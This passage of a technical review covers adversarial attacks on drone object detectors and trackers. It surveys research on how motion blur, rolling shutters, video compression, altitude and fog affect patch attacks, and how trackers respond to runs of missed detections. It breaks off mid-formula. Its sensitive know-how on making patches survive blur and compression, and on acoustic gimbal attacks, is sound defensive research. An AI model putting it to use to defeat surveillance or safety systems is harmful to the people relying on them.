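In *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025), Xi, Ru and colleagues measured how much motion blur weakens an adversarial patch. They made one patch in the ordinary way and optimised another with random simulated motion blur and a penalty on fine detail. They pasted both into 200 VisDrone images in which YOLOv5 had found every vehicle, then blurred the images with software. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed or misclassified the vehicle.

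As the blur length rose from 1 to 8 pixels, the ordinary patch's success rate fell from 87.6% to 42.3%, while the blur-trained patch's fell from 87.9% to 61.8%. The two patches performed almost equally well at 1 pixel, so a tester using only sharp images would have missed the gap of nearly 20 points at 8 pixels.

Xi and colleagues also tested the two changes separately at a blur length of 5 pixels. The ordinary patch succeeded on 45.5% of vehicles, the patch with blur training alone on 58.3%, the patch with the penalty on fine detail alone on 59.8%, and the patch with both on 64.7%. The overall gain was 19.2 percentage points, which their abstract reports as 19.2%. The penalty helped as much as the blur training, although it doesn't simulate blur. This agrees with the contrast formula, since coarse shapes lose less contrast when blurred.

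How these lengths compare with a real flight depends on which pixels they are measured in. If they are in pixels of the detector's input, a blur of 8 is close to the blur in the example flight when the frame is tiled. When the frame is instead shrunk by a factor of six, the example blur is 1.25 input pixels. But even short blurs weakened the blur-trained patch, which lost 2 to 6 points at a length of 1 and 17 to 20 points at a length of 3 across four versions of YOLO.

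Much of the ordinary patch's remaining 42.3% success rate probably comes from covering part of the vehicle. In *URAdv* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, patches of random colours made the detector fail on 32.3% of targets, compared with 82.0% for optimised patches. The two papers used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that strong blur removes most of the benefit of optimisation. Some of the failures may also come from the blur itself, because the success rate counts every vehicle that the detector gets wrong.

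*URAdv* trained patches on VisDrone images with twelve types of synthetic corruption, covering weather, noise and four kinds of blur. Only a tenth of the images were left clean. The 82.0% is an average over targets under all these conditions, with no separate figure for motion blur. The experiments also didn't include a patch trained only on clean images, so they don't show whether training with corruptions helped.

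In both papers, the group simulated all the blur and the patches. It did not print a patch or fly a drone over one, so it did not physically test the later paper's claim that its patches keep their resistance to blur across models "in the physical world".

Simulated blur can differ from real blur in shape and brightness. The usual software draws every point out into a straight streak of the same length, but on a drone, vibration bends the streaks, and tall or moving objects have streaks of their own. The camera also adds up light before the image processor applies its brightness curve, while most software averages finished pixel values, which makes bright details fade too quickly. Testers can check the size of these errors by comparing simulated blur with recorded blur. *TPatch* (2024) studies a patch that stays harmless until a particular blur activates it. The researchers drove a car at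 40 to 60 km/h in low light, compared the recorded blur with their simulation, and set the simulation's strength to match. In 500 images at that strength, ordinary driving blur never activated the patch.

Researchers still seldom do the equivalent for drones. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) is an attempt to sharpen drone video so that detectors work better, and its test on VisDrone footage also uses artificial blur.

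One test of a printed patch under real motion blur appears in *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a training method for aerial detectors. The researchers thought it unsafe to drive real cars fast in a small space, so they used three palm-sized replicas with pull-back motors. The patch still worked despite the blur. With patches on the moving replicas, an undefended detector gave the cars an average confidence of 0.11, a fine-tuned detector 0.23, and the detector with the new training 0.59.

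In the same paper's physical test without motion blur, the three values were 0.01, 0.38 and 0.75. With blur, the undefended detector's value rose and the other two fell. All three should have risen if blur had only weakened the patch, so perhaps it also made the cars harder to recognise. The new training had a drawback here too, since its detector did worse than the other two under blur when there was no patch. The test used three toy cars, too few to establish how large these effects are, and the blur came from the cars' movement, whereas a flying camera would blur the whole scene.

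### Trackers under synthetic and real blur

There is much more evidence on how blur affects trackers that are not under attack. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents UAV-C, a benchmark with 51 corrupted versions of each of 193 drone videos, 9,843 in all. The researchers ran 12 trackers that follow a single object from a box given in the first frame. Their main score, success, is the share of frames in which the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1.

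Motion blur reduced the trackers' success score by an average of 18.2% relative to clean video. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards or away from the scene, reduced it by 68.0%. Software added all these corruptions, and none of them is an attack. One of the four categories, which contains fog, rain, snow, frost and spatter, is labelled "adversarial" in the abstract but weather in the body of the paper.

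Motion blur lowered the benchmark's other score, precision, by 9.2%, half as much as it lowered success. Precision depends on how close the centre of the predicted box is to the true centre. The trackers often still located the object but drew the box badly, so a drone that steers by the centre of the box would be affected less than the drop in success suggests.

Corruptions did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. On their own, rain lowered the success score by 3.3%, defocus by 13.8% and Gaussian noise by 20.3%. If these losses had compounded independently, all three together would have lowered the score by about 34%, but the measured loss was 51.3%. Drones in bad weather routinely meet such combinations, so a benchmark that applies one corruption at a time overstates how safe a tracker is.

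The order of the trackers changed as well. The table shows the success scores of five of them.

| Tracker | Clean video | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSTrack | 69.3 | 56.4 | 20.4 |
| Aba-ViTrack | 65.8 | 51.4 | 18.1 |
| TransT | 65.5 | 54.8 | 14.4 |
| SiamBAN | 61.0 | 51.8 | 21.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | 60.4 | 50.6 | 22.9 |

Aba-ViTrack leads SiamBAN by 4.8 points on clean video but trails it by 0.4 points, close to a tie, under motion blur. A buyer who chose Aba-ViTrack for its lead on clean video would lose that advantage on blurred video.

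Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trackers which do well on clean video tend to stay ahead on corrupted video. Their scores support this for motion blur. Across all 12 trackers, the rank correlation between clean video and motion blur is 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For zoom blur it is only 0.13. TransT fell from sixth on clean video to last under zoom blur, while SiamRPN++ rose from eighth to first. Part of the zoom result may be an artefact. Zooming moves objects outwards in the image, so if the true boxes were not moved to match, even a perfect tracker would lose points.

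*Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides drone footage with real motion blur. The researchers flew a small commercial drone at 80 to 120 m, deliberately orbiting, rotating and changing speed, and recorded 42 sequences with about 38,000 frames. They note that older collections such as VisDrone and UAVDT come mostly from drones that were hovering or cruising slowly. Patch tests on VisDrone images therefore start from pictures that probably contain little real blur.

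Ye and colleagues ran 11 trackers on detections from a single detector. StrongSORT had nearly the best detection score but linked detections across frames less well than the leading trackers. Ye and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on the objects' appearance, which blur degrades. However, Deep OC-SORT used the same appearance model and linked the detections better, so blurred appearance can't be the whole explanation. The footage also combines blur with rapid changes of scale and viewpoint, and the overall scores don't separate their effects.

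Training against simulated blur seems to help with real blur. *Learning Motion Blur Robust Vision Transformers with Dynamic Early Exit* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a tracker to extract the same features from a sharp picture of its target and an artificially blurred copy. The paper also added a component that saves computation but slightly lowers accuracy. On real videos labelled as having motion blur in the UAVDT dataset, the two changes together raised precision by 7.0 points and success by 5.0.

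The same changes brought larger gains on videos labelled for camera motion (7.9 and 5.5 points) and for changes of scale (11.7 and 9.1). The blur training may therefore be improving the tracker generally, with no special effect on blur. Wu and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results don't show whether a tracker trained this way would resist a patch better.

### Blur and camera movement as the attack

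An attacker can also use blur as the perturbation. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) optimised motion blur on still images to make a classifier fail. Their method, ABBA, fooled the Inception-v3 classifier on 65.6% of images, compared with 34.7% for ordinary Gaussian blur and 30.0% for defocus blur. Neither of those is motion blur, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the optimisation contributed.

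A conventional noise attack fooled the same classifier on 97.8% of images, far more than the blur attack ABBA did. But ABBA was more effective against three classifiers trained to resist noise attacks. Images made to fool Inception-v3 also fooled these classifiers in 41 to 49% of cases with ABBA, compared with 10 to 21% with the noise attack. A defence that lowers the success of per-pixel noise may do much less against blur.

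ABBA can blur an object and its background differently. When Guo and colleagues made both move together, as they do when only the camera moves, the attack still succeeded 62.4% of the time. But ABBA also adjusts how much each moment of the exposure contributes to the image, whereas a real shutter weights all moments equally. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker couldn't control this weighting with a real camera, so the success rates apply to altered photographs, not to blur that someone could cause on a drone in flight.

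Other attacks disturb the camera itself. The Poltergeist attack of 2021 used sound to interfere with the motion sensors that a camera uses for image stabilisation, and the resulting blur made object detectors fail. *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes Banshee, an attack that applies sound to drone gimbals. It makes the camera's view drift, so that a drone following one person loses that person or switches to another.

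In simulation, with two gimbal models and five trackers, Banshee disrupted tracking in 96.1% of trials, although the abstract gives 98.3%. The drone switched targets in 80.6% of trials and lost its target in 15.5%. In bench and flight tests against a commercial drone, the overall success rate was 95.5%. The conference poster doesn't give the number of physical trials, so the uncertainty in the 95.5% figure is unknown.

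A per-frame robustness test could not have found this weakness. Each frame under Banshee can be a good picture from a camera pointing slightly the wrong way, because the attack adds no pattern to the scene and edits no pixels. A detector with 100% robust accuracy would report the people correctly, but the tracker would still attach the wrong identity to one of them.

### Rows read at different moments

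Many small cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row and distorts a scene that moves during the readout. If the example camera takes 20 milliseconds to read a frame of 2,160 rows, the ground moves 15 pixels in that time. Motion along the rows makes the picture lean, by about 1.6 pixels for a car that spans 225 rows. Motion across the rows stretches or shrinks the picture by 0.7%.

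These distortions are small, but OpenAI's adversarial cat stopped working when its image was enlarged by only 0.2%, so a pattern computed for a single view could fail because of these distortions alone. A patch optimised over many views should tolerate them easily. The patches that Shrestha and colleagues designed for drones already allowed for rotations of 20 degrees, and a lean of 1.6 pixels in 225 is less than half a degree.

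Vibration causes more trouble. If the camera shakes by a tenth of a degree each way, 100 times a second, the image moves about 5 pixels in each direction. With an exposure of 1/100 s, every row averages over one full shake, which produces blur about 10 pixels long. With an exposure of 1/1000 s, the blur shrinks to about 3 pixels at most, but the two ends of the car can be out of line by up to 6 pixels, because shortening the exposure doesn't reduce the distortion from readout.

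A rolling shutter also allows a kind of interference that tests on still photographs don't cover. A rapidly flickering light illuminates some rows of the image and not others, so the camera records stripes that a person at the scene wouldn't see.

It is unclear how much readout alone changes an attack. The studies that pasted patches into stored VisDrone images added no readout distortion. Du and colleagues filmed printed patches with real cameras, so their results include any readout distortion, but they had no comparison camera that read all its rows at once.

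### Compression before the detector

H.264 and its successor H.265 are the usual formats for drone video. The encoder cuts a frame into blocks and predicts each block from neighbouring pixels or from an earlier frame. It turns the prediction error into frequency components, divides each one by a step size and rounds to a whole number. The rounding discards information. In both formats the step size depends on a quality setting called QP:

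$$\text{step}=2^{(\text{QP}-4)/6}.$$

A QP of 28, which is a moderate setting, gives a step of 16.

At the usual ImageNet budget, a perturbation added before the encoder can move every pixel in an 8×8 block up or down by 4 levels. The squares of these changes sum to 64 × 4², or 1,024, and the transform can be scaled to preserve that sum. If the perturbation resembles noise, the transform spreads it over 64 components of about 4 each. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 16 turns anything below 8 into zero, so the perturbation disappears in a smooth, well-predicted part of the picture. If the perturbation is a regular pattern that falls into a single component, that component has a size of $\sqrt{1024}=32$, or two full rounding steps, and it survives.

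In textured areas, components already have sizable values, so adding 4 pushes about one in four of them to the next multiple of 16. Some of the perturbation therefore remains after rounding, mixed with a lot of rounding noise. At a QP of 16, the rounding step is only 4, and most of the perturbation would remain everywhere.

A printed patch starts with more contrast than a digital perturbation. On the example flight, black and white stripes 20 cm apart keep 30% of their contrast after blur, which is still up to 38 levels either side of grey, nearly ten times the digital budget. Colour survives less well, because drone video usually stores it at half the resolution in each direction. During steady flight, the encoder can also copy the patch from the previous frame and shift it, so once one frame has recorded the patch well, later frames tend to keep it. If a digital perturbation changes with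 every frame, the encoder can't reuse it this way and has to use more data to encode it each time.

Compression therefore does little to protect against large coarse patterns. It protects mainly against faint perturbations inserted before the encoder, and even this protection may be weaker than a simple test indicates. A test showing that compression removes ordinary perturbations does not show that it would remove those made by an adaptive attacker, who could include an approximate codec in the optimisation.

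Video quality also varies during a flight. When the radio link limits the data rate, the encoder has to use a larger quantization step for frames that are hard to predict, and a sudden turn produces many of them. The detector then receives its most heavily compressed frames just when blur from rotation is worst. ImageNet-3DCC applies compression and motion blur to separate copies of a photograph, but UAV-C's results for rain, defocus and noise suggest that testing compression and blur separately would understate their combined effect.

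There are also few measurements of how video compression affects attacks. Du and colleagues found that their printed roof sheet cut a car's objectness score to about a quarter in street footage. Ordinary video cameras compress what they record, so the patch presumably worked despite some compression, but they didn't compare the same footage at different data rates. The pasted-patch studies on VisDrone didn't run the images through a video encoder after adding the patch, so their success rates apply most directly to a drone whose detector reads uncompressed frames on board.

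## Altitude, viewpoint and weather: when the images themselves differ

Even a sharp, uncompressed drone frame differs from the photographs in COCO. The camera looks down from tens of metres up, the objects are small, and there may be fog or very little light. These are distribution shifts, or differences between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. They affect the detector's ordinary accuracy as well as any attack on it.

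### Ground photographs and drone images

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) used the 2017 edition of COCO, which has 118,287 training images, 5,000 test images and 80 categories. VisDrone has 10,209 still images and 288 video clips from 14 Chinese cities, with more than 2.6 million labelled boxes, according to Ye and Kyrkou's review. Its ten categories are all people or road vehicles. Some, such as vans and tricycles with awnings, have no counterpart in COCO, so a detector trained only on COCO has no label for them.

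COCO's photographs mostly show objects from the side, at about eye level. From a drone, little more than a car's roof may be visible, and a single image often contains many cars. AMVD, a second aerial dataset in the review, has 258,159 labelled vehicles in 9,048 images, or about 29 per image.

Detectors are less accurate on drone images. In Li, Chen and Hu's tests, an ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 62.2% AP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while Ye and Kyrkou list 21.7% for Faster R-CNN on VisDrone. The training and image sizes differ, so the comparison is rough. Object size is probably one reason for the gap. Li, Chen and Hu's detector scored 24.3% on small COCO objects and 52.6% on large ones, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5 and stricter.

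Drone datasets also differ from each other. Ye and Kyrkou trained and tested a medium-sized YOLO26 detector on two of them, and it scored 47.8% on VisDrone and 95.7% on AMVD. AMVD has only three classes and a uniform view from straight above, which make detection easier, but the number of classes doesn't explain the whole gap. On trucks alone, the detector scored 44.6% on VisDrone and 94.2% on AMVD, although the AMVD drones flew at 150 to 250 m. A robustness result from one aerial dataset may therefore not hold on another.

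A low clean score also makes an attack's effect hard to interpret. YOLO26 scored 21.3% on VisDrone's bicycles, so an attack can lower that score by at most 21.3 points. A tester who reported only the drop might conclude that the detector resists attacks on bicycles, when it rarely finds them even without an attack.

### How altitude shrinks a patch

On the example flight at 60 m, one camera pixel covers 2 cm of ground, and one pixel of the detector's input covers 12 cm after resizing. If a patch is $W$ metres wide, the drone flies at height $h$, the focal length is $f$ pixels and the software shrinks the frame by a factor $r$, the patch spans

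$$n=\frac{W f}{h\,r}$$

pixels at the detector. The table gives the result for a patch 1.2 m wide and for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with the same camera and the same resizing.

| Height (m) | Ground per detector pixel (cm) | Patch width (pixels) | Car length (pixels) | Car area (pixels) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 6 | 20 | 75 | 2,250 |
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 37.5 | 560 |
| 90 | 18 | 6.7 | 25 | 250 |
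| 120 | 24 | 5 | 18.8 | 140 |

When a drone climbs from 60 to 120 m, a square patch that took up 100 pixels in the image takes up only 25. The patch still hides the same share of the car, but its pattern can show far less detail.

The car loses pixels at the same rate. Above about 44 m it counts as a small object under COCO's rules. Above about 100 m it would be too small for the VisDrone patch test by Shrestha and colleagues, who left out anything under about 205 pixels. If a detector misses a patched car at 120 m, the patch may not be the cause. To find out, a tester needs the detection rate for unpatched cars at the same height.

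Tilting the camera has a similar effect. If it points 60 degrees away from straight down, the ground at the centre of the picture is 120 m away instead of 60 m. A patch on a car roof there is 5 pixels wide but only about 2.5 pixels high, because the camera sees the roof at a slant. The camera also sees the side of the car, which has no patch.

### A patch test at three heights

In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how altitude affects adversarial patches. They collected 6,284 images from a small drone at 50, 70 and 90 m, looking almost straight down, and labelled 90,886 vehicles. They used half of the data to train three detectors: YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR.

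The study tested three attacks with pasted patches. One is a white-box attack, which uses the detector's internals to optimise the patch. The other two are black-box attacks, which don't use the detector at all. The first of these optimises the patch so that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, classifies the vehicle as a boat. The second optimises it to move the vehicle's features in a network trained on ImageNet as far as possible from their normal values.

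The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with all vehicles treated as one class. "Own patch" means the white-box patch made for that detector.

| Detector | Patch | 50 m (%) | 70 m (%) | 90 m (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Random noise | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Own patch | 17.5 | 29.0 | 51.1 |
| DETR | None | 95.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
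| DETR | Random noise | 93.8 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| DETR | Own patch | 50.7 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| YOLOv8 | None | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| YOLOv8 | Random noise | 95.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| YOLOv8 | Own patch | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks stayed effective at all three heights. This is a fair summary of the white-box attack. At 90 m, DETR's own patch had little more effect than random noise, and the other two patches lost much of their effect. But the decline wasn't steady. The YOLOv8 patch did the most damage at 70 m, so a test at 50 m alone would have understated its effect.

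The black-box attacks were much weaker. The CLIP patch did noticeable damage only at 70 m, where it cut YOLOv8 to 83.0% and DETR to 81.1%, against 95.8% and 91.7% for random noise. At 50 and 90 m, its results were within three points of those for random noise, and the feature-based patch did no more damage than that at any height.

A patch made for one detector sometimes worked on another, but mainly at low altitude. At 50 m, the YOLOv8 patch cut DETR's score to 31.3%, a bigger drop than the patch made for DETR caused. At 90 m, DETR still scored 86.2% with the same YOLOv8 patch. The Faster R-CNN patch hardly affected YOLOv8.

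The patches were 50, 40 and 30 pixels wide at heights of 50, 70 and 90 m. A real sheet that spans 50 pixels at 50 m would span about 36 at 70 m and 28 at 90 m, so the pasted patches correspond to a sheet of nearly constant size. They are about 12% wider than the real sheet would appear at 70 m and 8% wider at 90 m, which favours the attacker. When Sun and colleagues cut the widths to 40, 30 and 20 pixels, YOLOv8 recovered to 98.6% at 90 m but still scored only 39.9% at 70 m.

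The number of pixels doesn't fully explain these results. A YOLOv8 patch 30 pixels wide left the detector at 84.2% at 50 m, 39.9% at 70 m and 74.5% at 90 m. The patch covers a smaller share of each vehicle at 50 m than at 70 m, which may be why it is less effective there. At 90 m it covers the largest share but is still less effective than at 70 m, and the experiment doesn't show why.

Random noise lowered these detectors' scores by about three points at most, but in the aerial tests by Shrestha and colleagues and by Woo and Lee, random patterns caused a large part of the total loss. The studies used different images, detectors and patch sizes, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, we can't assume that covering part of a car always accounts for much of a patch's effect.

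These results don't establish that flying higher protects a drone. Sun and colleagues optimised one patch for all three heights together. An attacker who knew the drone flew at 90 m could optimise for that height alone, or use a larger sheet. The test also used pasted patches, not printed ones.

### Robust backbones inside detectors

Drone developers rarely train a detector from scratch. They start with a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, already trained on ImageNet. Then they add the parts that draw and label boxes and train the whole detector on the new task, a step called fine-tuning. If a robust backbone stayed robust after fine-tuning, its robustness score on ImageNet would be useful to a drone developer even though the drone never performs the ImageNet task.

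In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this question for common corruptions. They took an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruptions (with ANT and DeepAug+), and a small Swin Transformer with ordinary training. They used each as the backbone of a COCO detector and of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, then applied 15 synthetic corruptions and measured the percentage of its clean score that each model lost.

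Much of the robustness carried over when the backbone was frozen and only the added parts were trained on the new task. In detection, noise lowered the ordinary ResNet's score by 36.1% and the DeepAug+ ResNet's by 16.4%. Weather effects lowered their scores by 17.6% and 11.3%, respectively.

Developers usually fine-tune the whole network instead, because it gives better accuracy. The table shows the average losses in that case.

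| Backbone | Loss in COCO detection (%) | Loss in segmentation (%) | Loss in CIFAR-10 classification (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 23.6 | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAug+ | 21.8 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary Swin Transformer | 18.1 | 15.3 | 7.3 |

The robust ResNets still beat the ordinary one in detection and segmentation, but the Swin Transformer, with no special training, beat them all. DeepAug+ had done best on ImageNet's own corruption test, so only the ranking among the three ResNets carried over to detection. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet beat the robust ones.

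Yamada and Otani also tried four backbones with adversarial training and concluded that it doesn't help corruption robustness carry over. Their figures are less clear-cut, because all four lost a smaller share of their COCO score (20.8 to 24.4%) than the ordinary ResNet did (26.5%). However, the backbones trained with larger perturbation budgets also had lower clean scores, and a detector can lose a smaller share and still end up less accurate.

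None of these tests involved an attack. Li, Chen and Hu did test detectors under attack, and began by checking earlier claims. One published defence had a reported score of 41.5% AP under attack on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset. When they kept the perturbation budget the same but let the attack take smaller steps, the score fell to 0.7%, so a detector's reported robustness can be badly wrong even before it is used on a drone.

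They then adversarially trained three kinds of detector on COCO, with and without a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under a 20-step gradient attack at 4/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone (%) | Adversarial training, robust backbone (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
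| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone added 7 to 9 points under attack and raised the clean scores too. This is good evidence that robustness gained on ImageNet can carry over to another task. ConvNeXt-T, which has higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than ResNet-50 (48.8% against 36.4%), also scored 4.3 to 6.9 points higher under attack in all three detectors. With only two backbones, though, there was only one ranking to test.

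The benefit of the robust backbone depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the detector. In their PASCAL VOC experiments, Faster R-CNN scored 32.2% under attack when they updated the backbone at a tenth of the usual rate. With the same optimiser at the full rate, it scored 21.2%, barely more than the 20.0% with an ordinary backbone. A developer who adapts a robust backbone to aerial images could lose most of its benefit in the same way. All of the researchers' comparisons used adversarial fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the benefit would survive ordinary fine-tuning, which is more common and takes less compute.

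For drones, the results on small objects matter most. With the robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors kept 54 to 55% of their clean score on large objects under attack, but only 37 to 42% on small ones. Their AP on small objects under attack, averaged over the stricter thresholds, was 5 to 7%. Almost everything in the resized frame of the example flight is small, so the overall COCO score overstates how robust these detectors would be on that flight.

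### Keeping the ranking but losing the score

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 classifiers trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They kept the task the same and attacked the classifiers on the original test images, on images from other sources, and on images with 15 types of synthetic corruption. For ImageNet, the other sources included ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. They also tried six attacks that differed from the one used in training.

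ImageNet models lost an average of 27 percentage points of robust accuracy when the images changed and 22 points when the attack changed. The best models lost the most, partly because they started with higher scores. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on changed images, while a much weaker model fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, so the gap between them narrowed from 27 points to 19.

The models' ranking changed much less. For most of the changes to the images, a linear fit on the models' original scores explained more than 90% of the variation in their new scores. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models listed in the paper, the rank correlation between original and changed images is 0.96, compared with 0.73 when the attack changes instead. One model moved from 70th to 3rd in the full ranking because it was unusually robust to the new attacks.

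This supports using a robustness leaderboard to choose between models for new conditions, but the line fitted poorly for some conditions a drone may meet, including fog, noise and low contrast. It fitted even worse when Li, Wang and colleagues left out the weaker models, so the ranking is least reliable among the good models a drone developer would be choosing from.

They also extended the fitted line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and it predicts 43% on changed images. That is a long extrapolation, since RobustBench's best ImageNet model is below 60%. The researchers also found training methods that beat the trend. Still, the prediction suggests that higher ImageNet scores alone won't produce a model that resists attacks on unfamiliar images.

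Adversarially trained classifiers can look better or worse than others on video, depending on whether the comparison adjusts for clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) includes such classifiers in a test on video frames, with no attack. They were 6.7 points more accurate on one dataset, and 4.9 on another, than expected from their clean accuracy. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those datasets than the same networks without that training. The second comparison matters more for a drone, since the operator could have used the ordinary network.

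None of these datasets contains images taken from a drone. If scores fall this far between two sets of ground-level photographs, they could easily fall as far or further on aerial images, but these results don't show how far.

### Fog and darkness

Fog mixes the light from the scene with a uniform grey. If $J$ is the brightness of a point in clear air and $A$ is the brightness of the fog, the camera records

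$$I = tJ+(1-t)A,\qquad t=e^{-3.9\,d/V},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the point and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which only 2% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 500 m, a drone at 60 m sees the ground at 63% of its normal contrast. At 120 m it sees 39%, so climbing costs contrast as well as pixels.

Fog, like motion blur, fades a printed patch along with the car beneath it, but not a digital perturbation added after capture. At 120 m in this fog, a change of 4 levels is as large, relative to the scene's contrast, as a change of about 10 levels in clear air. A fixed per-pixel budget of 4/255 therefore allows a stronger attack in fog.

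This may partly explain why fog did so much harm in *OODRobustBench*. The CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 30 points of robust accuracy in fog and 32 at low contrast, compared with 18 across all the changes to the images. On ImageNet, a model with 10 more points of robust accuracy on ordinary pictures had only about 1 point more in fog. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked the fogged pictures digitally, so their figures apply to tampering with the video and probably overstate how much fog helps someone with a printed sheet.

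Images are noisier in the dark because the sensor collects less light. Gaussian noise lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models by 9 points on average, but one model, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 points. That model ranked 22nd on the original images, and a test in good light would not have revealed the problem.

Testing a detector in fog or at night without an attacker doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack either. In the same study, CARD-Deck, the top method on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, classified 83.5% of the changed CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.5% under attack.

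Ye and Kyrkou report that most aerial datasets were collected in good weather and that few labelled images show heavy rain, fog, snow or night. EVD4UAV has some snowy landscapes, but most of its images come from cloudy days and only about a tenth from dusk. Researchers therefore tend to add bad weather with software, as UAV-C does for trackers. Synthetic fog often has the same density across the whole image, and synthetic darkness may leave out headlights and the blur from longer exposures, so passing these tests does not show that a model can handle real conditions.

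### Newer and larger detectors

Detectors have improved on clean drone images. In Ye and Kyrkou's tests, a medium-sized YOLOv5 scored 36.2% on VisDrone, and a YOLO26 with about the same number of parameters scored 47.8%. The tests included no attacks and did not score fog or darkness separately, so they don't show whether robustness rose, fell or stayed the same.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever object a user names in text, could remove one difference between COCO and drone images. A user could ask for a tricycle with an awning even if no training label had that name. Many of these detectors build on CLIP or similar models, which are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites earlier work that attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. If that is right, the benefit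 for a drone depends on how many of the training pictures show the ground from above, in poor weather or at night.

It is still unclear whether such models have narrowed the gap between still-image robustness and robustness in the air. To find out, researchers would need to compare old and new detectors on the same aerial images, in clear air, fog and darkness, with and without an attack designed for each detector. They would need to report scores separately for each height and each degree of fog, because an average could hide the point at which a detector stops working.

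## Many frames instead of one: temporal errors and tracking

Scores split by height or weather still count single frames, but a drone that follows a car acts on the output of a tracker, which combines many frames. Suppose a tracker drops an object after 30 consecutive misses, or one second of video at 30 frames per second, and an attack makes the detector miss a car in 80% of frames. If each frame fails independently of the others, the probability that 30 given frames all fail is

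$$0.8^{30}\approx 0.001.$$

If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the attack works in every frame of a clip or in none, the probability is 0.8. A per-frame test gives a score of 80% in both cases.

### Runs of misses

Most footage lies between these extremes. In a simple model, the detector still misses the car in 80% of frames overall, but after a miss, it misses the car in the next frame with probability $q$. The probability that it misses the car in 30 given consecutive frames is then $0.8\,q^{29}$.

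| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses (frames) | Probability that 30 given frames all fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 (independent) | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.60 |

These figures are for one particular second of video. A longer flight gives the attack more chances, so the result also depends on the length of the test clip. Over a minute, or 1,800 frames, the probability of at least one run of 30 misses would be about 36% even if failures were independent.

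Failures on a drone are probably closer to the correlated case, because a patch has nearly the same size, angle and lighting in neighbouring frames. Sun and colleagues tested patches that worked at some heights and hardly at all at others, so a drone climbing above such a patch might miss the car for several seconds and then detect it steadily. Du and colleagues' objectness ratios from drone footage are averages, so they don't show whether the low scores came in one long run or were scattered.

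### Where a tracker repairs an error and where it keeps one

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a tracker that follows several objects at once usually joins the detector's boxes into tracks in four steps.

For each track, the tracker stores a position and a velocity, and uses them to predict where the object will be in the next frame. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates motion from noisy measurements. On the example flight, a parked car moves about 4 pixels per frame across the detector's input. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the tracker moves the box by 4 pixels, and the box should still be close to the car.

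The prediction fails when the camera's motion changes during a run of misses. A tilt of 30 degrees per second would shift the image by nearly 9 extra pixels per frame. After five missed frames, the predicted box would be about 44 pixels out of place, more than the car's length of 37.5 pixels.

**Association.** The tracker matches new detections to predicted boxes, usually by IoU. For two boxes of equal size and length $\ell$, with one displaced by $s$ along its length,

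$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\ell-s}{\ell+s}.$$

If the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3, it will accept a box up to 20 pixels from the example car's predicted position. This threshold rejects false alarms elsewhere in the picture, but a false box close to the car can take over its track.

**Update.** The tracker then corrects its prediction $\hat{x}$ towards the detected position $z$:

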